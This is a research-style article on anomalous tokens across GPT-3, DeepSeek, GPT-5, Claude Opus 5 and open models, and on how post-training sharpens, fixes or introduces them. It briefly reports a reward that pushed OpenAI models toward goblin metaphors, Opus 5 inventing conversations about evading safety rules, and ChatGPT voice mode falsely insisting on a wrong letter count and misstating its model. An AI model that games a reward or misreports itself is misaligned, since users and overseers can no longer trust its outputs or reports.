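In early 2023, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 showed the probabilities behind an answer, so users could compare what base and tuned models would output after the same anomalous token. The base models were ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and the later code-davinci-002.

OpenAI made two widely used models from code-davinci-002. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF.

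The prompt was a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", followed by the start of a reply ("The word is" and an opening quotation mark). The table shows the probabilities of two possible next tokens, "dis" (as in "disperse") and "dist" (as in "distribute").

| Model | Training | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | base | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning | 99.99% | 0.0000004% |
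| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci | base | 0.037% | 0.003% |
| curie | base | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| babbage | base | 0.018% | 0.003% |
| ada | base | 0.011% | 0.057% |

The base model, code-davinci-002, gave nearly equal probability to two wrong answers, and each tuned model strongly favoured one of them. The other base models gave both answers very little probability, so the error evidently came from code-davinci-002 and not from the tokenizer alone or the prompt's wording. Li and colleagues later got "Distribute" from text-davinci-003 with their own prompt.

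Tuning seems to have sharpened an existing mistake. The odds of "dist" against "dis" rose from about even in code-davinci-002 to about 670 to 1 in text-davinci-003. Training that multiplies a reference model's probabilities would be expected to produce this kind of change. If code-davinci-002 was close to the reference model and β was 0.1, a reward difference of 0.65 would be enough to produce the increase. The answer is less likely to have come from text-davinci-002, which gave "dist" a probability of about four in a billion.

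There is no evidence that OpenAI's labellers preferred either word. Text-davinci-002 often put nearly all its probability on its first choice, whatever the subject, and this tendency would turn a slight lean towards one wrong answer into near-certainty. The labelled answers in its training data also came from a mix of earlier trained models, so it may have picked up some of their confidence.

The figures also limit how probable a correct repetition could have been. In the base model, all tokens other than "dis" and "dist" share about 35 per cent of the probability, so the token that would begin a correct repetition can have no more than that. The limit is about 0.016 per cent in text-davinci-003 and less than 0.01 per cent in text-davinci-002. Tuning clearly did not make the correct answer likely, but it may not have lowered its probability much either, because the correct answer may already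 have been very improbable in the base model.

Research on newer models suggests that reinforcement learning often works this way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a base model with tuned versions on competition maths problems from AIME 2024. At the positions where the predictions differed most, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had mainly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Supervised fine-tuning had more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. In code-davinci-002, both "dis" and "dist" must have been in the top three, because at most one token could have ranked above them with the remaining 35 per cent of the probability. However, maths problems are very different from anomalous tokens, and in the code-davinci-002 comparison the supervised model also stayed within the base model's top three.

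The other tuned models fit the sharpening account less well. Each was compared with base models to find one that also gave an unusually high probability to a first token the tuned model strongly favoured. The prompt was again a request for " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the supplied beginning of the reply varied.

| Tuned model | Favoured token | Probability | Highest base model | Next base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
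| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24.43% | ada, 0.296% | davinci, 0.204% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65.17% | babbage, 0.461% | code-davinci-002, 0.186% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 11.91% | curie, 2.790% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67.23% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 22.75% | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% |

The match between text-curie-001 and curie is convincing, because curie gave "Go" almost 400 times the probability that any other base model did. The matches for ada and babbage are much weaker. Babbage gave "An" about 2.5 times the probability that the next base model did. But it led by the same factor on "inc", the favourite of text-davinci-001, whose name indicates that it descends from davinci. A margin of this size evidently isn't enough to identify which base model a tuned model came from.

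Text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta match none of the base models. Davinci, the obvious candidate for their base model, gave "inc" a probability of 0.003 per cent, so tuning would have had to increase it about 26,000-fold. Either instruction tuning can introduce a new wrong answer, or OpenAI tuned a version of davinci that the comparison did not include.

"Re" and "An" could be common ways for the smaller models, text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001, to begin a reply, whether or not the prompt contains an anomalous token. Running the same prompt with an ordinary word would have settled this, but the comparison had no such control. The published probabilities also cover only one anomalous token, although sampled answers to several others showed similar resemblances between related models.

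In those samples the tuned models' odd answers had more structure than the base models', even at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most likely token. The smaller base models varied so much from run to run that it was hard to tell whether the token had any particular effect. A tuned model can therefore look more anomalous than its base model even when the fault came entirely from the base model.

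### The case of " petertodd"

The probabilities for " SolidGoldMagikarp" cover only the first token of an answer. Longer answers also show changes of tone. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) studied a token that appears to come from a Bitcoin developer's name, though most of the outputs are unrelated to that person. The study used the base model davinci and two tuned models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003.

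When asked for a poem about " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta mostly wrote about death, tyranny, decay and the end of the world. Fewer poems were affectionate or about cryptocurrency. The base model, davinci, rarely wrote a poem. When Watkins added a preamble describing a conversation with a friendly assistant and began the reply with "Sure, here is a poem about", davinci usually continued with a vague substitute such as "him", "you" or "that word".

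With the same preamble, text-davinci-003 wrote competent, cheerful verse about courage, wisdom and beauty, but rarely about " petertodd". In 2,000 runs, only 12 poems mentioned " petertodd" (0.6 per cent, which the post misprints as 6), while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", 488 " Pyrrha", 485 " Skydragon" and 168 " Tsukuyomi". " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are also anomalous tokens, and come from the names of characters in a Japanese mobile game.

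The poems are an imperfect comparison of tone, because the preamble asks for a friendly assistant and Watkins gave davinci-instruct-beta a plain request. Questions about which fictional or religious figure is closest to " petertodd" give a better comparison, because both tuned models received the preamble. In 250 answers about the Bible, davinci-instruct-beta named Satan 75 times and Judas Iscariot 22 times, while text-davinci-003 settled on the priest Melchizedek. For *Star Wars*, the most common answers were the villain Darth Sidious and the robot C-3PO.

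The temperature-0 answers to "petertodd is the archetype of" followed the same pattern, with davinci and davinci-instruct-beta both describing an anti-hero and text-davinci-003 describing a hero. Watkins credits RLHF with the reversal, which is plausible because raters are unlikely to have rewarded menacing answers. But text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002, so its base model may already have associated the token with something different. Davinci and davinci-instruct-beta are closer to a before-and-after pair, and in their case the dark tone remained after instruction tuning.

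A similar test of " Leilan" gave more stable results. Watkins had each model complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times and counted the themes.

| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |

All three models treated " Leilan" as some kind of goddess, and the tuned models did so more consistently. The character in the game is a fire dragon, and no traditional mythology has a goddess of that name. Watkins suggests that the models learned this association from writing about Tell Leilan, an ancient city in Syria. If so, the token gained some meaning in pre-training, and tuning made the models' use of the token more consistent without correcting it.

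The preamble cannot account for the change of subject in text-davinci-003's poems, because when Watkins asked for a poem about a made-up string, the model wrote a bland one about that string. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins measured the substitution more systematically by combining 96 ways of making the request with 48 types of text, from psalms to customer complaints. For each of the 4,608 prompts, Watkins recorded the five most likely tokens after "Sure, here is a [type of text] about" and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each averaged 0.22 and " Pyrrha" averaged 0.11, while " petertodd" itself was further down the list.

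The wording of the request influenced what the model substituted for the token. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", while a warning in aid of world domination led to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics. This suggests that the token gave the model little definite information and that the model relied on the rest of the prompt to choose a subject.

Some associations specific to " petertodd" survived in text-davinci-003. When the model was asked what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation, almost 60 per cent of its answers mentioned AI or computer algorithms and almost 25 per cent mentioned Ultron. When the question instead used the invented name "petertogg", or " gmaxwell", another anomalous token derived from a Bitcoin developer's name, only about 4 per cent of answers mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron.

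Whatever caused the improvement in tone, text-davinci-003 still failed at the task because its pleasant poems were almost never about the name in the request.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed a newer pair of models from a single base model. DeepSeek-V3 is a general chat model, while R1 learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a post from January 2025, catalogues their failures. Both models are tuned, so the catalogue can show whether two kinds of post-training lead to different failures, but not how the base model behaved.

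The search began with V3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A filter removed those with non-standard characters, including most of the Chinese, and left 70,698. V3 was then told to repeat each one, using two slightly different instructions. Many of the failures were fragments that the model completed, such as "CHANTABILITY", which became "MERCHANTABILITY". Others had no obvious relation to the input. V3 treated " Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or an abbreviation containing the letter M, and when asked about "John Nameeee" it wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist.

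According to the post, all of V3's anomalous tokens carry over to R1, but the full search ran only on V3, and the evidence for R1 comes from hand-picked tokens. Those examples show that R1 failed on many of the same tokens, sometimes in ways that V3 could not. R1 occasionally mistook " Nameeee" for the special marker that ends its reasoning, so it stopped reasoning too early and became confused. When given one of the English anomalous tokens alone, it often answered a very specific arithmetic question that was not in the prompt. DeepSeek trained R1 heavily on maths, which may explain why the questions were arithmetic.

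R1's training also seems to have created an anomaly. V3 can repeat the end-of-reasoning marker like ordinary text, but R1 has learned to use it as a control signal and misreads it in a user's message. When the user switched to R1 in a conversation where V3 had already handled the marker correctly, R1 recognised it from the context. R1 then tried to end a reasoning section that had already ended, treated its own output as a reply from the user, and looped. The marker's rows are presumably well trained in R1, so this failure is a learned association that post-training introduced.

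Anomalous input can also weaken the effects of assistant training in general. When a prompt contained very many special tokens, the DeepSeek models stopped behaving like a chatbot and continued text much as a base model would. Shorter prompts made of non-special anomalous tokens later had the same effect, although the exact conditions are unclear. Post-training had apparently taught the models to act as assistants in familiar contexts, but not in contexts made mostly of tokens they could not interpret.

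### Missing information about the training data

OpenAI and DeepSeek have not published the examples they used to tune these models, so researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone why a token improves or still fails after tuning. If it improves, the developer may have trained on it directly, or the model may have become better at copying in general. If it still fails, the examples may never have included it, or they may have included it without effect. Researchers also cannot rerun the GPT-3 comparisons with better controls, because OpenAI withdrew the models in January 2024.

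Vicuna-13B is a partial exception. Its developers fine-tuned a Llama model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Li and colleagues found that Vicuna's anomalous tokens made up 3.7 and 3.9 per cent of all tokens in two public collections of such conversations. In the smaller collection, that is about 10 million occurrences.

If Vicuna's own training data was similar, the model still failed on tokens that appeared many times in its fine-tuning data. Few of those conversations would have involved spelling a string or counting its characters, and tokens this common probably fail for reasons other than under-trained rows. Still, the figures are good evidence that ordinary exposure during fine-tuning is not enough for a token to pass all three tests.

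Li and colleagues also compared Vicuna with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The two shared 955 anomalous tokens, an overlap of 42 per cent. Some versions of Vicuna are built on the first Llama and others on Llama 2, so the two models may not share a base model. If they do, post-training changed the list considerably. The study did not include the base models, so it cannot show which failures either model's tuning removed or added.

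No one appears to have published a test of one open model's whole vocabulary before and after post-training. Llama 3.1 would be suitable because Meta released base and tuned versions with the same 128,256 tokens. Tang and colleagues tested every token in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version and found 22,026 that failed at least one test, but all ten models they examined were tuned. Testing the base version as well, with three-shot prompts for both, would show which failures were already in the base model, which tuning fixed and which it introduced. The same experiment on the Allen Institute's OLMo models would be more informative because their post-training data is public, so researchers could also check whether the repaired tokens were the ones that appeared in it.

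## Changes seen in deployed models

Companies update chatbots that are already in use, so an anomalous token can stop causing problems overnight. The cause could be further training, a new tokenizer, a different model under the same name, or a change in the computers that run the model. Companies rarely say which it was, and users tend to assume it was training.

### ChatGPT in February 2023

On 14 February 2023, less than two weeks after the first reports about anomalous tokens, ChatGPT stopped failing on them. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" on request, and its poems about " petertodd" became bland. Watkins thought OpenAI had patched the tokens, which was a reasonable assumption given how much attention they were attracting.

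By January 2024 Watkins had come to doubt it. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* suggests that around that date OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-3.5 that used the r50k_base tokenizer (50,257 tokens) with one that used cl100k_base (about 100,000 tokens). The new tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several tokens, which the model can copy like any other unfamiliar string. Watkins inferred the switch from ChatGPT's behaviour and cites no confirmation from OpenAI.

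If Watkins is right, the episode is not evidence about fine-tuning. A model's tables have one row per token, so OpenAI could not have attached a new tokenizer to the old model without replacing most of those rows. The new model has no row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" that fine-tuning could have repaired.

Training on the published tokens would fix those tokens and leave unpublished ones broken. A new tokenizer would fix all the old tokens except the few it still keeps as single tokens, and it would introduce new anomalous tokens. The forum post *SmartyHeaderCode* (2023) fits the tokenizer explanation. It attributes the disappearance of the old failures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to their different tokenizer, and it describes anomalous tokens in the new vocabulary. For example, users found that the models treated " ForCanBeConverted" as a different word in different contexts, such as "impossible" in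 one story and "innovate" in another.

### The " davidjl" token

Most of the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had found no longer caused failures in GPT-4, but " davidjl" still did. It appears to have survived into the new vocabulary, which would make it a good test of the tokenizer explanation. Goodside (2023) posted examples in which GPT-4 tried to repeat the token and wrote "jdl", "jndl", "jspb" or "JD" instead. The titles that ChatGPT generated for the conversations also contained errors, which differed from the errors in the conversations themselves.

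The string " davidjl" probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in the same counting forum that produced " SolidGoldMagikarp". Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”*, reported that the string has its own token, number 23,282, and presumed that it dated from GPT-2. GPT-2's vocabulary also has a token with that number, so the number alone doesn't prove that GPT-4's vocabulary contains the " davidjl" token.

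GPT-4's behaviour is better evidence. Goodside found that the failure occurred only with the leading space and disappeared when the prompt gave the name in pieces for GPT-4 to join, as one would expect if " davidjl" is a single token with a poor embedding row. GPT-4 could write the name even though it could not read it, but it may have used several shorter tokens, so its success does not show that the output row for " davidjl" was sound. The wrong answers also kept some of the right letters, which suggests that the embedding row carried a little information about the spelling.

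GPT-4 went through RLHF before its release, but users were still reporting the same failure in January 2024. The token was on Rumbelow and Watkins's published list, so a company training its models on that list would probably have included it. The persistence of the failure is therefore evidence against a targeted repair, at least in GPT-4, and the tokenizer explanation easily accounts for it.

### A changed answer from davinci-instruct-beta

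The response of davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, to one anomalous token changed during 2023, and a tokenizer switch cannot easily explain the change. Early that year, Watkins prompted the model to repeat "?????-?????-", a token made of question marks and hyphens. It produced the same insult every time, and a popular YouTube video recorded the behaviour. When Watkins tried the prompt again at the end of the year, the model repeated the token correctly in about 97 per cent of runs and produced the insult in the other 3 per cent.

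Its answers about " petertodd" had changed much less. When told to repeat that token at temperature 0, the model had originally produced either a gloomy sentence about the unfairness of the world, spelled out with hyphens, or a long run of the letter n, about equally often. In late 2023 it still produced the run of n's, but the gloomy sentence now fell into a loop after the same opening. Watkins could still get the original sentence by mostly taking the most likely token and occasionally taking another from the top five.

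These small differences make a new tokenizer unlikely, since the model evidently still processed " petertodd" as the same odd token. They are also evidence against training aimed at anomalous tokens, which would be unlikely to fix "?????-?????-" but not the more notorious " petertodd". Watkins doubted that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for this purpose, because the company had bigger concerns and was about to withdraw the model. More general fine-tuning remains a possible explanation.

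A change in hardware or software could also be responsible. Computers round numbers at every step of the calculation, and the rounding depends on the chip and number format. This hardly matters when one answer scores much higher than the others, but it can decide between two answers with nearly equal scores. The split of 97 to 3 is consistent with such a near-tie. If the score gap between runs were roughly normally distributed, its average would be only about 1.9 times its standard deviation. Another possible explanation is that a few requests reached machines still running the older version. No published evidence distinguishes between these possibilities.

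Whatever the cause, the result corrected Watkins's earlier conclusion that GPT-3 was incapable of repeating such tokens, which the researchers had at first called "unspeakable". A small change was enough to make one of them repeatable, so the correct answer had probably been almost as likely as the insult before the change. At temperature 0 the user sees only the top-ranked answer, and cannot tell whether the correct one was a close second, which post-training could easily promote, or had almost no probability. One token tested with one wording is not enough to show how common close seconds are, and Watkins did not report whether the model could also spell the token.

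### gpt-oss and GPT-5

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Their model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss* (2025), states that all stages of training used the same tokenizer, so post-training did not change the vocabulary. The tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends GPT-4o's tokenizer with tokens for formatting conversations. Anyone can now inspect gpt-oss's embedding rows for a vocabulary largely shared with OpenAI's closed models.

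*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) measured the length of every embedding row in GPT-oss. About 936 rows had a length near 2, while the longest rows for English tokens exceeded 240. The tokens with very short rows probably never occurred in training, so weight decay shrank their rows. They are reserved tokens and isolated bytes, which people rarely if ever enter in ordinary text. Users are more likely to meet tokens that occurred a few times in training, but these are harder to find by row length because many of the oddest had unusually long rows.

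In the post's test, GPT-5 responded to a request to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population" with a Malayalam word for "people". GPT-5 had evidently learned roughly what the token meant during training, since an untrained embedding would not lead to a near-synonym.

The post also tested whether models could translate the Chinese tokens with the longest rows, many of them phrases from gambling and pornography sites, and identify their language. Each token was tested four times. Of the 49 tokens in the results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. GPT-5 mini, which has the same tokenizer, got only 4 right every time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was always correct. The phrases can therefore be translated, but Claude also learned from different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokenizer. Translation is also a different test from repetition,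 but the results show that a heavily post-trained model from 2025 could not interpret many entries in its own vocabulary.

### Gambling phrases in the output

In early 2026, phrases of this kind began to appear in answers to prompts that did not contain them. In Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* (2026), users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, described lottery slogans in messages and code. The slogans appeared where the model should have issued a tool call, a structured command to run a program or edit a file. One user saw them in long conversations with GPT-5.3-Codex, but not when an earlier Codex model did the same task. Another reported that GPT-5.2-Chat wrote slogans in place of a tool call and then repeated the start of the command until the user restarted the server.

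Later threads described similar failures. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a company using GPT-5.4 in its product said the problem had started a week earlier, with no change on its side. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes scheduled tasks that produced a normal report and then stray lottery phrases. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, the original poster could no longer reproduce the fault after removing two settings that restricted tool calls, but was not sure the settings had caused it.

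The Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *为什么 ChatGPT 总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that Chinese phrases advertising pornography and gambling began to appear in August at the end of the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations. The article traces them to the tokenizer, which OpenAI built partly from Chinese spam. It cites research finding that advertising makes up 68 per cent of the four-character Chinese tokens in this vocabulary and 98 per cent of those with six or more characters. It suggests that the title-writing model sometimes fails to stop at the end of a title and produces whatever token comes next. This is the reporters' inference, as OpenAI has not explained how it generates titles.

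Training that makes a token less likely does so mainly in contexts like those in the training examples. It may have had little effect in a long conversation or a bungled tool call that resembles none of them. This would explain why a model could avoid such tokens in common situations and still output them in unusual ones, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation for its closed models.

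OpenAI's support staff said on 25 July that they knew of the problem and expected future models to resolve it. By October, after the release of GPT-6, ifanr found that the phrases had almost disappeared from answers and had become rarer in titles. OpenAI may have trained the models not to produce them, blocked the tokens or fixed the way the models end an answer. No published test covers GPT-6's whole vocabulary, so it is also unknown whether GPT-6 can repeat or spell the tokens themselves.

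### Creature words

Post-training sometimes introduces new oddities. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the change in unusual detail and reports that, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and that of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

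OpenAI traced the habit to Nerdy, one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. The company then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher.

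The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to Nerdy. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. Some of these examples were answers from earlier models, so a habit that reinforcement learning had strengthened could pass into the next model's training data.

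OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4, but OpenAI attributes this to the retirement of the personality, which would reduce mentions even if the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI's account contains no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, so it does not show how well they worked.

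The goblin habit is nearly the opposite of an anomalous token. GPT-5.5 can presumably process "goblin" normally and could repeat or spell it, but it used the word too often. Post-training can control this directly because the word appears in sampled answers, whereas the correct repetition of some anomalous tokens does not. Even so, OpenAI first had to find the reward responsible, and several months passed between the first complaints and the changes to training.

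### Unfinished prompts in Claude Opus 5

In July 2026 users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 behaved strangely when given the text "see the below", followed by a dash on a line of its own (*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, 2026). Claude often replied with a long text that seemed to belong to somebody else, such as a message from a troubled user or a transcript of a conversation. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* concludes that Claude was completing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would, which is a simpler explanation than its initial suggestion that Claude was revealing other people's prompts. Consistent with this, "See the math proof below" produced a proof.

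The phrase consists of ordinary words, although people have cited it as a glitch token, and quite different strings have the same effect. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports a related case, measured with 1,369 calls to the model. Three hyphens, which mark a dividing line in Markdown, produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens, many of them complete stories or essays. Replies to two hyphens averaged 96 tokens, and Claude correctly said that the message looked empty. Some replies continued the user's text from exactly where it stopped. For example, after a document header ending in "post", one reply began with "_id", completing the word "post_id".

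The system prompt made a large difference. These are the results of sending three hyphens directly to Anthropic's API.

| Instructions before the conversation | Reasoning | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | off | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| None | on | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | on | 1 of 12 |
| Description of a chat between Claude and a user | on or off | 0 of 24 |

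The tokens were the same in every row of the table, so a poor embedding cannot explain why the documents appeared in some conditions and not in others. Claude seems to have treated the message as part of a document unless something indicated a conversation. Austin's Nerdy Things attributes the trigger to Markdown's grammar, but this explanation fits only loosely, because a lone ">" or "1." is also valid Markdown and had no such effect. The groups were small, and Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, but the effect of describing the conversation is large enough to be credible despite these limitations.

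The comparison with a base model is also imperfect. Commenters on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* noticed that the invented texts contained Claude's own verbal habits, and that many were conversations about delusions, flattery or attempts to evade safety rules. One suggested that these conversations came from a safety-oriented stage of post-training, although another suspected that people mainly posted the most striking examples. If the first commenter is right, post-training influenced what Claude wrote even when it was not acting as an assistant. The DeepSeek models also stopped behaving as assistants when a prompt consisted mostly of anomalous tokens. Claude, however, could read every token but had no sign that a person was talking to it.

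### Identifying the model behind an answer

Reports about the Opus 5 case soon conflicted. One commenter got the effect about 70 per cent of the time, while another failed to get it in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website, then succeeded through the developer interface. The kind of dash also mattered. A third person found that some accounts never showed the effect, even with the same subscription and settings. Some people thought Anthropic had patched the website. The reports would be equally likely if Anthropic had sent different accounts to different versions of the model, or had changed only the instructions that precede each conversation.

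Even the model name shown to users may be wrong. In *Ask HN*, a discussion from February 2026, a Codex user posted logs in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, users made a similar complaint about ChatGPT in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, and OpenAI replied that it was investigating. A model's description of itself is no more reliable. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that it runs on GPT-6 and wrongly insists that "seventeen" contains three e's. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, and because "seventeen" is a common word, the mistake is more likely due to a general weakness at counting letters than to an anomalous token.

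A single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model has an anomalous-token behaviour. In October 2026 a user reported that ChatGPT produced three screens of nonsense when asked to translate a sentence containing "полупозвонок", a Russian medical term for a malformed vertebra. In *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (AndroidInsider.ru, 2026), the reporter tried the word and got a normal translation. Neither the user nor the reporter established that the word is a single token. If a failure occurs in 3 per cent of runs, as the insult from davinci-instruct-beta did by the end of 2023, one attempt will usually miss it, and an observer would need about 99 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

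Repeated runs can show that a service fails on a string at a particular time, and later runs can show that the failure has stopped. Entering the string in pieces can then help locate the fault, as it did for " davidjl". A correct repetition proves that the system can produce the string under at least one set of conditions. To attribute an improvement to fine-tuning, though, an observer would have to know that the tokenizer, the preceding instructions and the machinery had all stayed the same, and only the company running the service can know that.

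## Vocabulary-wide tests of instruction-tuned models

User reports cover only the strings that somebody typed. To find out how common anomalous tokens are in a tuned model, researchers have to search its whole vocabulary. The simplest way is to ask the model about every token in turn, but this is slow. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested eight models this way, none with more than 13 billion weights, and took an average of six hours per model. In most searches from that time, researchers therefore tried to predict which tokens would fail and tested only those.

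### Predicting which tokens will fail

Land and Bartolo, in May 2024, made their predictions from the weights. Nearly every vocabulary has some entries that training cannot have used. When Chizhov and colleagues applied the method to code-writing models, they took these entries from Google's reserved tokens for CodeGemma and from spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary for Qwen2.5 Coder. The rows of such entries show what an untrained row looks like in that particular model. If ū is their average, the cosine distance between it and another token's output row uᵢ is

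d(i) = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. A token with a small distance probably had little training, and a very short embedding row is a second warning sign. Only the 2 per cent of tokens that look least trained go on to the repetition prompts, with their threshold of 1 per cent.

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B and 462 in Llama 3 70B, out of a vocabulary of 128,256. They tested only a shortlist of tokens, so such counts cannot exceed the shortlist's length. Where most shortlisted tokens fail, as in Qwen1.5's largest chat model, there are probably more under-trained tokens among those left off the shortlist.

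Li and colleagues' search program, GlitchHunter, relies on their observation that anomalous tokens tend to have embedding rows close to one another. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests about 5 per cent of the tokens in each. It then drops every cluster whose sample contained no failures and repeats the process on the rest until there are no more clusters to drop. This took about 73 minutes per model instead of six hours. More than 99 per cent of the tokens it reported were anomalous, but it missed 37 per cent of those a full search found. The full searches covered seven models with three tokenizers and found 7,895 anomalous tokens among 182,517 vocabulary entries.

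The method in *GlitchMiner*, from October 2024, looks for uncertainty. When the model has to repeat token t, the entropy of its prediction is

H(t) = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

which is large if the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Measuring this for every token would cost as much as testing them all, so the program measures it for one token t₀ and estimates it for others from the gradient:

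H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − eₜ₀),

where eₜ is the embedding row of t. The estimate is reliable only over short distances. The program therefore considers the 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from whichever of them has the highest measured entropy. A token counts as anomalous only if the model fails to repeat it under all three prompt templates.

The entropy-based search found an average of 980 anomalous tokens among the first 2,000 it tested in each of ten instruction-tuned models. With the same number of tests, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886, which is modestly fewer, and GlitchHunter found 93. Searching by entropy can miss tokens that a model gets wrong with high confidence. When asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-002 gave 99.99 per cent of its probability to one wrong answer, so its entropy was close to zero. If post-training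 makes a model more confident in a mistake, it also makes that mistake harder to find by entropy. On average, though, anomalous tokens still had much higher entropy than normal ones in all ten models.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 1,000 tokens that looked least trained by Land and Bartolo's measures all failed the repetition test. Instruction tuning had left these tokens recognisably under-trained, and the measures still predicted the model's behaviour. They predicted failure less reliably in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, 664 of the first 1,000 tokens failed.

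### Ten tuned models in 2026

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten post-trained models instead of a shortlist. They used the repetition, spelling and length tests from GlitchQuiz, a test set introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same group. The vocabularies had 1.84 million entries in total, so the three tests required more than 5.5 million answers. Like Li and colleagues, they counted a token as anomalous if it failed any one test.

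| Model | Vocabulary | Fail any test | Share of vocabulary | Fail repetition | Share of failures that are length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.86% | 16,884 | 19.51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.38% | 10,049 | 15.05% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 12.50% | 17,377 | 20.86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 | 13.20% | 12,204 | 16.72% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.75% | 21,740 | 17.99% |
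| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 | 14.20% | 18,444 | 23.02% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 20,426 | 15.80% | 11,126 | 21.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.17% | 11,733 | 24.73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.42% | 23,464 | 27.20% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.50% | 3,058 | 29.49% |

Mistral-7B had the highest failure rate and by far the smallest vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest failure rate, with a vocabulary almost eight times as large, even though a larger vocabulary has room for more rare strings. Mistral-7B is also one of the smallest and oldest models in the group, so its high rate may have more to do with the model than with its vocabulary.

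### Models that share a vocabulary

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a tokenizer, but the 8B model failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878. At least 6,148 tokens must therefore fail in the smaller model and work in the larger one. The way the tokenizer splits text cannot be a sufficient cause of those failures.
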